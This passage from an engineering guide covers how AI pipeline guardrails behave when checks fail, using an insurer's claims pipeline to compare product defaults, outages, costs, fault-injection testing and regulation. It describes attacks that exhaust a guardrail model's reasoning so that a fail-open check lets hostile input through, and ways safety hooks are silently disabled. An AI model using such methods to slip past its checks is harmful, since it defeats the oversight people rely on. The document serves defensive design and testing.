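The last line covers garbled replies and any verdict that the code doesn't recognise. The builder then has to decide whether "unavailable" claims should wait, go to a clerk or continue to the model. Many commercial products have a default for this, but the defaults differ.

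### What products do by default

AISIX, a gateway made by API7, passes an application's requests to language models and can check the content on the way. *Guardrail Behavior*, part of its documentation, covers failed checks. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a similar product, whose guardrails were in beta in May 2026. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* covers the filter that runs alongside OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Anthropic documents hooks, checks or other scripts that Claude Code runs at set points, such as before each command.

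| Product | Default when a check can't finish | How to get the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| AISIX, version 0.11.0 or later | Blocks the request | Set `fail_open` to true |
| Databricks' gateway | Blocks the request | Use Log mode, which also stops enforcing violations |
| Azure OpenAI's content filter | Completes the request unfiltered | Write code that looks for the filter's error |
| Claude Code hooks, on most events | Lets the action go ahead | Set `onFailure` to "block" |

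Most of these guardrails detect harmful content or private data, not missing input. But a missing-input check added to one of these products behaves the same way when it fails.

API7 changed the default for `fail_open` from true to false in version 0.11.0 of its AISIX gateway. Under the old default, AISIX let requests through unchecked when it couldn't reach a guardrail's outside service. Upgrading can make some pipelines less strict, though, because keyword and personal-data guardrails used to ignore `fail_open`. If a builder set it to true when it had no effect, newer versions let through content that the gateway can't read.

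AISIX runs no guardrails on its routes for uploading and downloading files, whatever the value of `fail_open`, and its usage records don't show that these files went unchecked. If the insurer uploaded scanned claims through these routes, a builder who saw `fail_open: false` might wrongly assume that a guardrail had checked every scan. *Guardrail Behavior* advises builders to screen such files before they reach the gateway.

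The Databricks gateway blocks a request if the guardrail model fails, times out or returns a reply that the gateway can't parse. Each guardrail call gets up to two attempts of 15 seconds. A guardrail model that a customer sets up runs with its owner's permissions, so a routine staff change can cause a failure. If the owner loses access to the underlying model, the call fails and the gateway blocks the request. A backup model takes over only after certain errors, such as an overload or a server fault, so it may not help with a lost permission.

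The gateway returns `DEADLINE_EXCEEDED` when a guardrail times out and `BAD_REQUEST` when it finds a violation, so the insurer could hold a claim after a timeout and send it to a clerk after a violation. Log mode, which is for trying out new guardrails, silently lets requests through when a check fails. A week without recorded violations could therefore mean that the guardrail found nothing or that it never ran.

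When Azure's content filter is down or too slow, the failure is easy to miss because the request still completes and returns status 200, the usual code for success. The response also contains an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises builders to check for. A pipeline that reads only the status code therefore fails open. Withholding every response that contains the error makes it fail closed.

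A Claude Code hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2. Many programs signal failure with code 1, but Claude Code normally treats that as an error that doesn't block the action. The same applies if a hook can't start, so a mistyped path to a safety script disables the check. If a hook that runs before a command times out, the command still goes through the normal permission process, which may require a person's approval.

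From version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to "block" so that a failed hook stops the action. The setting has no effect on hooks that run when the model is about to finish. Blocking at that point would make the model keep working, and Anthropic notes that the model can't repair a hook that won't run.

The default can also vary between computers. On Windows machines that lack Git Bash, some failed hooks block the action even without the setting. They stop blocking it after Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, is installed. A builder should therefore set the behaviour explicitly.

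### Why Google and Cloudflare moved towards failing open

The main argument for failing open is that a broken check can otherwise take down a working service. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reprints Google's report on an outage caused by a broken check. Google's Service Control component checks requests to its cloud services against policies such as usage limits. On 12 June 2025, a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds. New code in Service Control could not handle the blanks, so the component crashed repeatedly around the world.

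Engineers disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google promised to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that the component can still serve requests when a check fails.

Failing open is easy to defend for a usage limit, because the likely harm is that some customers exceed their allowance for a few hours. It would be much harder to defend for authorisation, which the wider system also handles, because strangers could gain access to private data. Google doesn't specify in its report which checks will fail open.

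A blank setting can also disable a check without crashing it. Suppose the insurer's 200-word minimum arrived as a blank field and the code read it as zero. The length check would pass every claim and raise no error. A check should confirm that its settings are present and plausible before using them.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had a similar outage on 18 November 2025. A faulty file for its bot-detection module disrupted the network for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare concludes in *Code Orange* (2025) that the software should have fallen back on validated default settings or, failing that, the network should have let traffic through when the module broke. A few hours of weaker bot detection would have done much less harm than error pages on customers' websites.

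Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had finished the resulting changes. Where possible, its systems now "fail stale", meaning they use the last good configuration. Otherwise, each system fails open or closed depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. The bot module fails open. The insurer could apply the same rule to its check's settings, such as the list of printed headings to subtract from a form.

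Failing closed can also lock out the people who need to fix the problem. During the two outages that prompted *Code Orange*, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed. In November, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their dashboard, because the login page relied on Cloudflare's check that visitors are human, which was also down. For the same reason, the insurer's clerks should be able to open stopped claims when the checking service is unavailable.

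These outages show that failing closed can be very damaging, but public incident reports are probably a biased sample. Customers notice the outage when a check fails closed, and the company has to explain it, whereas a check that fails open can let bad requests through for months without anyone noticing or writing a report.

### Outages that nobody sees and attacks that cause them

An outage is a bad time to rely on people noticing mistakes. During Google's outage, some customers lost their monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud, and Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status service was down too. If the insurer's check and its alerts used the same provider, failing open could send out wrong letters while the alerts were down.

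An attacker may also cause the outage. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks in which text planted in a document makes a guardrail's model reason at great length. Guardrails tested separately used 13–63 times as many tokens, and responses in complete systems took up to 148 times as long. At that rate, a check that normally takes half a second would take 74 seconds, which exceeds the 30 seconds that Databricks allows.

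If the guardrail fails open, the attacker gets past it. Failing closed is usually better when the check prevents serious harm, but the attacker can still stop legitimate work, and one document can delay other agents that share the guardrail. The paper calls for guardrails that limit the resources each check can use. A character count is a safer first check partly because it involves no reasoning for this attack to exploit.

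A check that still works can also deny people service. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that use adversarial prompts or tampered training data to make safeguards block legitimate requests. A fail-open setting doesn't help, because the safeguard still returns a verdict and the pipeline enforces it. A sudden rise in the refusal rate could signal such an attack, so the insurer should monitor refusals as well as crashes.

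When a check fails on a customer's document, the pipeline can run the check on a known-good claim. If the check works on that claim, the fault probably lies in the customer's document, which should go to a clerk. If the check also fails on the known-good claim, it is probably down. Without this test, one document that crashes the check could make a fail-open pipeline stop checking everyone's claims.

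### An outage of the blank-claim check

The insurer's 10,000 claims a month come to about 500 each working day. Suppose the blank-claim check is down for a day. If the pipeline fails open, the 2% of claims that are blank reach the model, which writes a wrong letter for 40% of them at a cost of $200 each:

2% × 40% × $200 = $1.60 per claim

| Behaviour during the outage | Cost per claim | Cost of a one-day outage |
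|---|---|---|
| Hold claims until the check returns | $0.50 | $250 |
| Fail open | $1.60 | $800 |
| Have clerks handle every claim | $5.00 | $2,500 |

Holding is cheapest, and failing open is much cheaper than handling every claim by hand. The table leaves out the cost of clerks handling the blank claims that the check or the model later refuses. Including it would add ten cents a claim to holding and six cents to failing open, which doesn't change the order. Handling every claim by hand would also give clerks 500 claims in a day when they normally get about 100, so many would have to wait anyway.

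If a wrong letter cost $625, failing open would cost 2% × 40% × $625, or $5 a claim, the same as handling every claim by hand. If a wrong letter cost more than $625, manual handling would be cheaper than failing open. In the earlier example, wrongly rejecting a claim for a destroyed home costs $2,000, so failing open would cost $16 for each of these claims. Holding them would still be cheapest, at $0.50, if they could wait.

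Refusing an emergency repair claim costs the insurer $40, or $10 with a fast queue, mainly because it delays work that often can't wait. Failing open costs $1.60, so the pipeline should keep processing emergency repair claims even while it holds ordinary ones.

The comparison also depends on how long the outage lasts. If the $0.50 is the cost of each day's delay, holding stays cheaper than failing open for just over three days. The insurer should therefore set a deadline, perhaps two days, after which a manager decides what to do with the held claims.

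It also assumes that the outage is unrelated to the number of blank claims, but a fault in the upload service could blank out files and crash the check at the same time. If 10% of claims were blank during the outage, failing open would cost an average of $8 per claim, more than handling them all by hand. The two costs are equal when 6.25% of claims are blank.

A backup check could be cheaper than any of these options. Suppose the main check measures ink on the page and, when it fails, the pipeline counts the extracted characters instead, which catches 90% of blank claims (an invented figure). Even if the model wrote a wrong letter for every blank claim the backup missed, those letters would cost 2% × 10% × $200, or $0.40 per claim. The backup has to run on separate software, or the same fault could stop both checks.

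When the main check is working again, the pipeline should release the held claims gradually. In Google's largest regions, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on, which slowed the recovery. A claim that has crashed the check two or three times should go to a clerk, because releasing it could start the outage again.

### How false refusals accumulate

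The case for failing open is stronger when a check is often wrong. If the blank-claim check wrongly refused 10% of readable claims, these refusals would cost an average of $0.49 per claim. Held claims would still incur this cost once the check was working again, so holding would cost $0.99 per claim, closer to the $1.60 for failing open. If the check wrongly refused more than about 22% of readable claims, failing open would be cheaper than holding.

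A pipeline with several checks can refuse a lot of good input even when each check seems acceptable on its own. If five independent checks each block 10% of good requests, about 59% (0.9⁵) pass all five and the pipeline blocks the other 41%.

| Number of checks | Good requests blocked, 10% per check | Good requests blocked, 2% per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
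| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |

For the insurer, 41% would be about 4,000 of its 9,800 readable claims a month and would cost $20,000 in clerks' time. That is more than the $16,600 that blank claims cost when the only guardrail is an instruction in the prompt. A team can easily reach this point if it adds a check after every incident and looks only at how often the new check is wrong.

Real checks aren't fully independent, since one faint scan might fail the legibility check, the length check and the model judge. The total share of good claims wrongly blocked could range from 10%, if all five checks block the same claims, to 50%, if they never overlap. The insurer can find its own figure by running all five checks on the same sample of good claims.

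Outages add up in the same way. A check that is down 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Five such checks with independent outages would stop a fail-closed pipeline for about three and a half hours a month. Letting the less important checks fail open would reduce this downtime without weakening the checks that prevent serious harm.

### Choosing a behaviour for each step

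A single fail-open or fail-closed setting for a whole pipeline will be wrong for some of its steps. The table gives a default for each kind of step, to use when the main check is down and no backup is available. Harm is "high" if failing open would cost more on average than having a person do the work. For the insurer's blank-claim check, that means an error that costs more than $625. Whenever a step continues without its check, the pipeline should record this so staff can review the result later.

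| Can the insurer undo it? | Harm if wrong | Can it wait? | What to do when the check fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Yes | Carry on and recheck later | Keywords for an internal archive |
| Yes | Low | No | Carry on | Suggested replies for a clerk on a call |
| Yes | High | Yes | Hold | Suspending a customer's policy |
| Yes | High | No | Send to a person at once | Freezing an account during suspected fraud |
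| No | Low | Yes | Hold until a deadline | An ordinary decision letter |
| No | Low | No | Carry on | A decision on an emergency repair |
| No | High | Yes | Hold, then send to a person at the deadline | Rejecting a claim for a destroyed home |
| No | High | No | Send to a person at once | The same rejection on the last day the law allows |

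## Testing whether a pipeline refuses when it should

Even if a builder chooses the right behaviour for every step, a coding mistake or a setting that does nothing can still let the pipeline send letters about blank pages. Testers can find such faults by breaking things on purpose and checking whether a letter goes out. Someone who didn't build the pipeline can do this with its code, a test copy, and an outbox that records letters instead of posting them.

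### Reading the code for failures that become output

The tester should start at the line of code that sends the letter and work backwards, listing every route that leads to it and checking each one for code that turns a failure into an ordinary value or an approval.

| What the code does | Example | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Catches an error and carries on | Returns an empty string when extraction crashes | The crash looks like a blank claim |
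| Fills in a default value | Uses 0 when the amount is missing | The letter offers the customer $0 |
| Stops only for a known bad verdict | Stops if the verdict is "blank" | An empty or garbled verdict counts as approval |
| Searches a reply for a word | Approves any reply that contains "sufficient" | The reply "insufficient" counts as approval |
| Approves if every check in a list passed | Uses Python's `all` function | If the list fails to load, the claim passes |

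The last fault is easy to miss because Python's `all` returns true for an empty list. This is logically correct, since the list contains no failed check, but the code should also confirm that the number of checks that ran matches the number expected. To fix the word search, it should accept only a reply that is exactly "sufficient".

A text search for words such as `except`, `catch`, `default` and `fail_open` finds many of these places. It won't find a framework's built-in default, because the builder never had to write it in the code, so the tester should look up what each framework does both when a check fails and when a check can't finish.

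Some default values are harmless, such as an empty string for a customer's missing middle name. A default needs changing if it could make the letter wrong.

### A grid of faults

Reading the code shows where a pipeline might fail open, and fault injection tests whether it does. The tester takes a good claim, replaces one item passed between steps with a faulty one, and runs the rest of the pipeline as usual. In the insurer's pipeline, these items are the uploaded file, the extracted text, the policy clauses and the model's reply. Each cell below gives the status the pipeline should record.

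| Fault | In the file | In the text | In the clauses | In the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No file | Extraction failed | No usable clauses | No complete letter |
| White space | Blank page | Extraction failed | No usable clauses | No complete letter |
| Error page | Damaged file | Extraction failed | No usable clauses | No complete letter |
| Cut off partway | Damaged file | Extraction failed | No usable clauses | No complete letter |
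| Wrong document | Wrong document | Wrong document | No usable clauses | Wrong document |
| Wrong language | Unsupported language | Unsupported language | No usable clauses | No complete letter |
| Timeout | Unavailable | Extraction failed | Unavailable | Unavailable |

To test how the pipeline handles a wrong document, the tester can supply another customer's claim, clauses from another policy, or a letter about somebody else. The blank-claim check also needs testing, with verdicts that are empty, garbled or late. In each case, the pipeline should record "unavailable".

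A short program can run the whole grid:

```
for each boundary and each fault:
    empty the outbox
    result = run_pipeline(good_claim, put fault at boundary)
    confirm that result.status is the expected status
    confirm that the outbox is empty

empty the outbox
run_pipeline(good_claim)
confirm that the outbox holds one letter
```

The outbox matters more than the wording of the model's reply. A pipeline fails the test if the model writes "I'm unable to assess this claim" and that message is posted to the customer. If the model invents a burst pipe but code withholds the letter, the pipeline passes that part of the test. The good claim at the end is necessary because, without it, a pipeline that refused everything or had a broken outbox would pass by leaving the outbox empty in all 28 cells.

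The insurer's code returns typed refusals, but it would still fail some of these tests. If the page is legible and the extraction step returns nothing, the code records "blank page" and the customer gets a message about turning the form over. If the policy search returns no clauses, the code doesn't stop the run, so the model has to draft a decision without them.

When only the model can stop a letter, one run isn't enough. A model that refuses 60% of the time would pass a single run 60% of the time, but ten runs in a row only 0.6% of the time. The tester should therefore repeat these cells and count any letter as a failure. The status also shows what stopped the run. If a run with no clauses ends in "no complete letter" instead of "no usable clauses", the pipeline relied on the model to refuse.

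Some cells may have no practical check. For example, code may not be able to tell that a policy clause is missing its last sentence. The tester should mark such a cell as a known gap so that nobody later assumes it passed.

### Comparing results with and without the input

A pipeline could stop at every fault in the grid and still write letters that ignore the claim. To test for this, Asadi and colleagues recommend modality-ablation testing, which compares a model's outputs with and without a given input. For example, if the outputs barely change when an image is removed, the model isn't using the image.

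For the insurer, the tester turns off the hard stops in the test copy and has the model draft two letters for each of 100 past claims, one with the claim's text and one without. Half the claims should be approvals and half denials. Suppose the model approves everything when it has no text. Its two decisions would then match for only the 50 approvals if it reads the claims properly, but for all 100 claims if it ignores the text. With 90 approvals, the figures would be 90 and 100, which are much harder to tell apart.

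A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so a third draft, made with the text again, shows how much of the change is ordinary variation.

A large difference shows only that the text affects the letter. To check that the model uses the right part of the text, the tester can change one fact. If the policy starts on 1 March, changing the date of the burst pipe from 3 March to 27 February should turn an approval into a denial.

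In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison to investigate whether two open vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, ignore images they have received. They labelled a response to a real image as a mirage if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict this label from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request.

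The training examples were pairs of reworded questions about the same image, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic. On a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%, the simplest probes on the models' main internal signal scored 57–75%. This suggests that some trace of the behaviour is present inside the model even when it has the image, and that a successful upload doesn't prove the model used the file.

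The evidence is limited, partly because a model that correctly reads a normal X-ray as normal would get the mirage label if it also says "normal" when there is no X-ray. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image did better, at 71–97%. But the label depends on how similar the model's responses are with and without the image, so some of that improvement may come from how the label is defined. Ben-Levi and colleagues also describe their results as correlational.

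The researchers propose that mirages occur either because the model answers from the wording of the question or because it behaves as though it had formed a false picture. If so, removing giveaway wording from questions would prevent only some mirages. They haven't yet tested this by changing the model's activations to see whether its answers change. Builders who use a model through a company's API usually can't read its activations, but they can still compare its outputs.

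The same comparison can show which test questions are worth keeping. Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean method removes every question that any of three models can answer correctly without the image. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This may be because the model often repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image.

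On two of the three benchmarks, the second- and third-ranked models swapped places after cleaning. A builder relying on the full test to choose between models could therefore pick the wrong one. The cleaned questions are useful for ranking models, but they were chosen to be difficult, so they don't show how accurate a pipeline will be on ordinary input.

### Scoring refusals and answers together

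A tester has to measure both how often the pipeline acts on bad input and how often it fails on good input. FailSafeQA, a benchmark by Kamble and colleagues that uses company reports, has a score for each error and a formula that combines them.

The robustness score, R, measures how well a model answers when it should. Each task has five answerable versions: the original, one with spelling mistakes, one with words left out, one without financial terms, and one with scanning errors in the document. A task counts towards R only if the model gives an acceptable answer to all five. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 92–95% of the tasks in each version, but its R was only 0.85 because it failed on different tasks in different versions.

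The grounding score, G, is the average of the refusal rates for missing and irrelevant documents. For OpenAI's o3-mini, those rates were 51% and 67%, so its G is 0.59.

The combined score is:

(1 + β²) × R × G / (β² × G + R)

β sets the balance between the two, and Kamble and colleagues use 0.5. For o3-mini, with an R of 0.90, this gives:

1.25 × 0.90 × 0.59 / (0.25 × 0.59 + 0.90) = 0.63

For Palmyra-Fin, with an R of 0.83 and a G of 0.80:

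1.25 × 0.83 × 0.80 / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.83) = 0.81

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by R × G shows what β does:

(1 + β²) / (β²/R + 1/G)

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which R has a weight of β² and G has a weight of 1. When β is 0.5, G counts four times as much as R. A lower β reduces the weight on answering and favours models that refuse well.

| β | o3-mini | Palmyra-Fin |
|---|---|---|
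| 0 (only G counts) | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Palmyra-Fin scores higher than o3-mini when β is below about 2.2, and o3-mini scores higher above that. The ranking therefore depends on β, which the builder should choose deliberately.

The formula also leaves out how often bad inputs arrive. Suppose the insurer is choosing between two checks for blank claims, with R as the share of readable claims a check accepts and G as the share of blank claims it refuses. The costs below assume that every blank claim a check misses leads to a wrong letter.

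| Check | Blank claims refused | Readable claims accepted | Combined score (β = 0.5) | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100% | 90% | 0.98 | $5,900 |
| Lenient | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | $3,440 |

The strict check has the better score but costs $2,460 more a month. Only 2% of claims are blank, so its false refusals cost more than the ten wrong letters it prevents. It would be cheaper only if more than about 4.4% of claims were blank. A combined score can help a builder shortlist models, but the final choice should use the two error rates, the number of claims of each kind, and the cost of each error.

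### How many tests are enough

Catching every blank claim in a small test is weak evidence that a check rarely misses them. If a check misses a proportion p of blank claims, the chance that it catches all n independent test claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. A check that misses 1% would catch all 300 claims in a test about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%.

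| Blank claims tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Blank claims missed each month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of the limit. At the insurer, a 1% failure rate would cost up to $400 a month in wrong letters. If one test fails, the insurer would need 473 tests to support the same 1% limit.

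The tests have to be independent. Running the same blank page through a character count 300 times gives no more information than running it once. The sample should include different scanners, phones, paper colours and forms. If 300 pages came from only six scanners, and each scanner's pages always passed or failed together, the sample would amount to six tests. Six passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%.

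The insurer also needs to test a similar sample of readable claims. If the check accepts all 300, it could still wrongly refuse 1% of readable claims, or 98 a month, which would cost $490. That is close to the cost of two wrong letters, so the insurer has little reason to test for one kind of error much more than the other.

After the team changes a check to fix a failure, the claims that revealed the failure no longer give a fair estimate of the error rate. The team can still use them to confirm that the fault hasn't returned, but it needs new claims to estimate the error rate again.

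### When to run the tests again

The results apply only to the model version tested. A newer model can be worse at refusing, as GPT-5.2 was compared with GPT-5.1. Asadi and colleagues also found that the latest version of a model sometimes had a higher mirage rate than older ones. The insurer should rerun the tests before every model change, and use a dated model version where the provider offers one so the model doesn't change unannounced.

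Other changes can matter as much. New extraction software might output text for blank pages, a framework update might change a default, and a redesigned form might have more printed words to subtract. The grid is small enough to run after every change to the code or settings. The larger samples are worth repeating when the model, the prompt, the extraction software or a threshold changes.

### Counts that reveal a broken check

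Tests before release can't detect a check that stops working next month. The insurer's logs record the reason for each refusal, so a daily count by reason can reveal many such failures. These are the normal figures for its 500 claims each working day:

| Daily count | Normal figure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blank page" refusals | 10 | Falls to 0 | The check isn't running, or its setting is blank |
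| "Too short" refusals | 90 | Falls to 0 | The code is reading the minimum length as zero |
| "Unavailable" results | Near 0 | Rises | An outage, or a document that crashes the check |
| Letters about nearly empty pages | 0 | Any | Extraction is inventing text |

If 2% of claims are blank, independently of one another, a working check on 500 claims a day would find no blanks about once in 24,000 days. One day without a "blank page" refusal is therefore enough reason to investigate. A partial failure takes longer to detect. If the check began missing half the blank pages, it would find an average of five a day, but a working check also finds five or fewer on about 7% of days. Over a five-day week, the count would fall from about 50 to 25, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

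The total refusal rate can hide a failed check. If the blank-page check fails and the word count then stops the same claims, the total stays at 100 a day, but the customers get the wrong message and the insurer loses one of its two layers without noticing.

To count letters about nearly empty pages, the insurer needs a measurement independent of the check. Otherwise, a grey background could cause errors in both the check and the count. The monitor could use the size of the compressed image, since a blank page usually compresses to a small file. Clerks could also compare a random sample of letters with the original scans each week, which may reveal faults that nobody thought to count.

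The insurer can get a faster warning by planting a test claim every hour. The claim is a blank page under an invented customer's name, with the insurer's own office as the address. If the pipeline writes a letter, the letter goes only to the office, and staff know that the check has failed. Changing the page each hour tests more than one kind of blank.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

Outside standards support this kind of testing but leave the details to the builder. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) is part of a voluntary AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. Under one of its outcomes, Measure 2.6, an organisation demonstrates that its system can fail safely, particularly when it operates "beyond its knowledge limits". An insurer could use its test results for blank and irrelevant claims as part of the evidence for this.

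Other parts of the framework cover documenting those limits, testing in conditions similar to real use, and monitoring the system in production. NIST also recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers. It recommends that organisations record the risks they can't measure, as they would record the known gaps in the fault grid. The framework doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or specify whether failing safely means stopping or carrying on.

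The EU AI Act is binding, but the relevant rule covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may provide this resilience through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

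The introductory text of the EU AI Act (extract in *AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes a fail-safe plan as a way for a system to safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or goes outside set boundaries. This is close to failing closed when input falls below a minimum threshold. But the plan is only an example of a possible measure, so the Act doesn't require every high-risk system to stop whenever input is missing.

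These duties don't apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A pipeline that writes decisions on water damage doesn't fit that description, but an insurer in the EU should get legal advice before assuming that the pipeline is exempt. If a high-risk system was on the market before the rules' start date for such systems, the rules generally apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date.

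Builders don't yet have an official robustness test to follow. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes completing and recording tests of the system under difficult or imperfect conditions. A dated copy of the fault grid, with the model version and the result in each cell, would be useful in that record.
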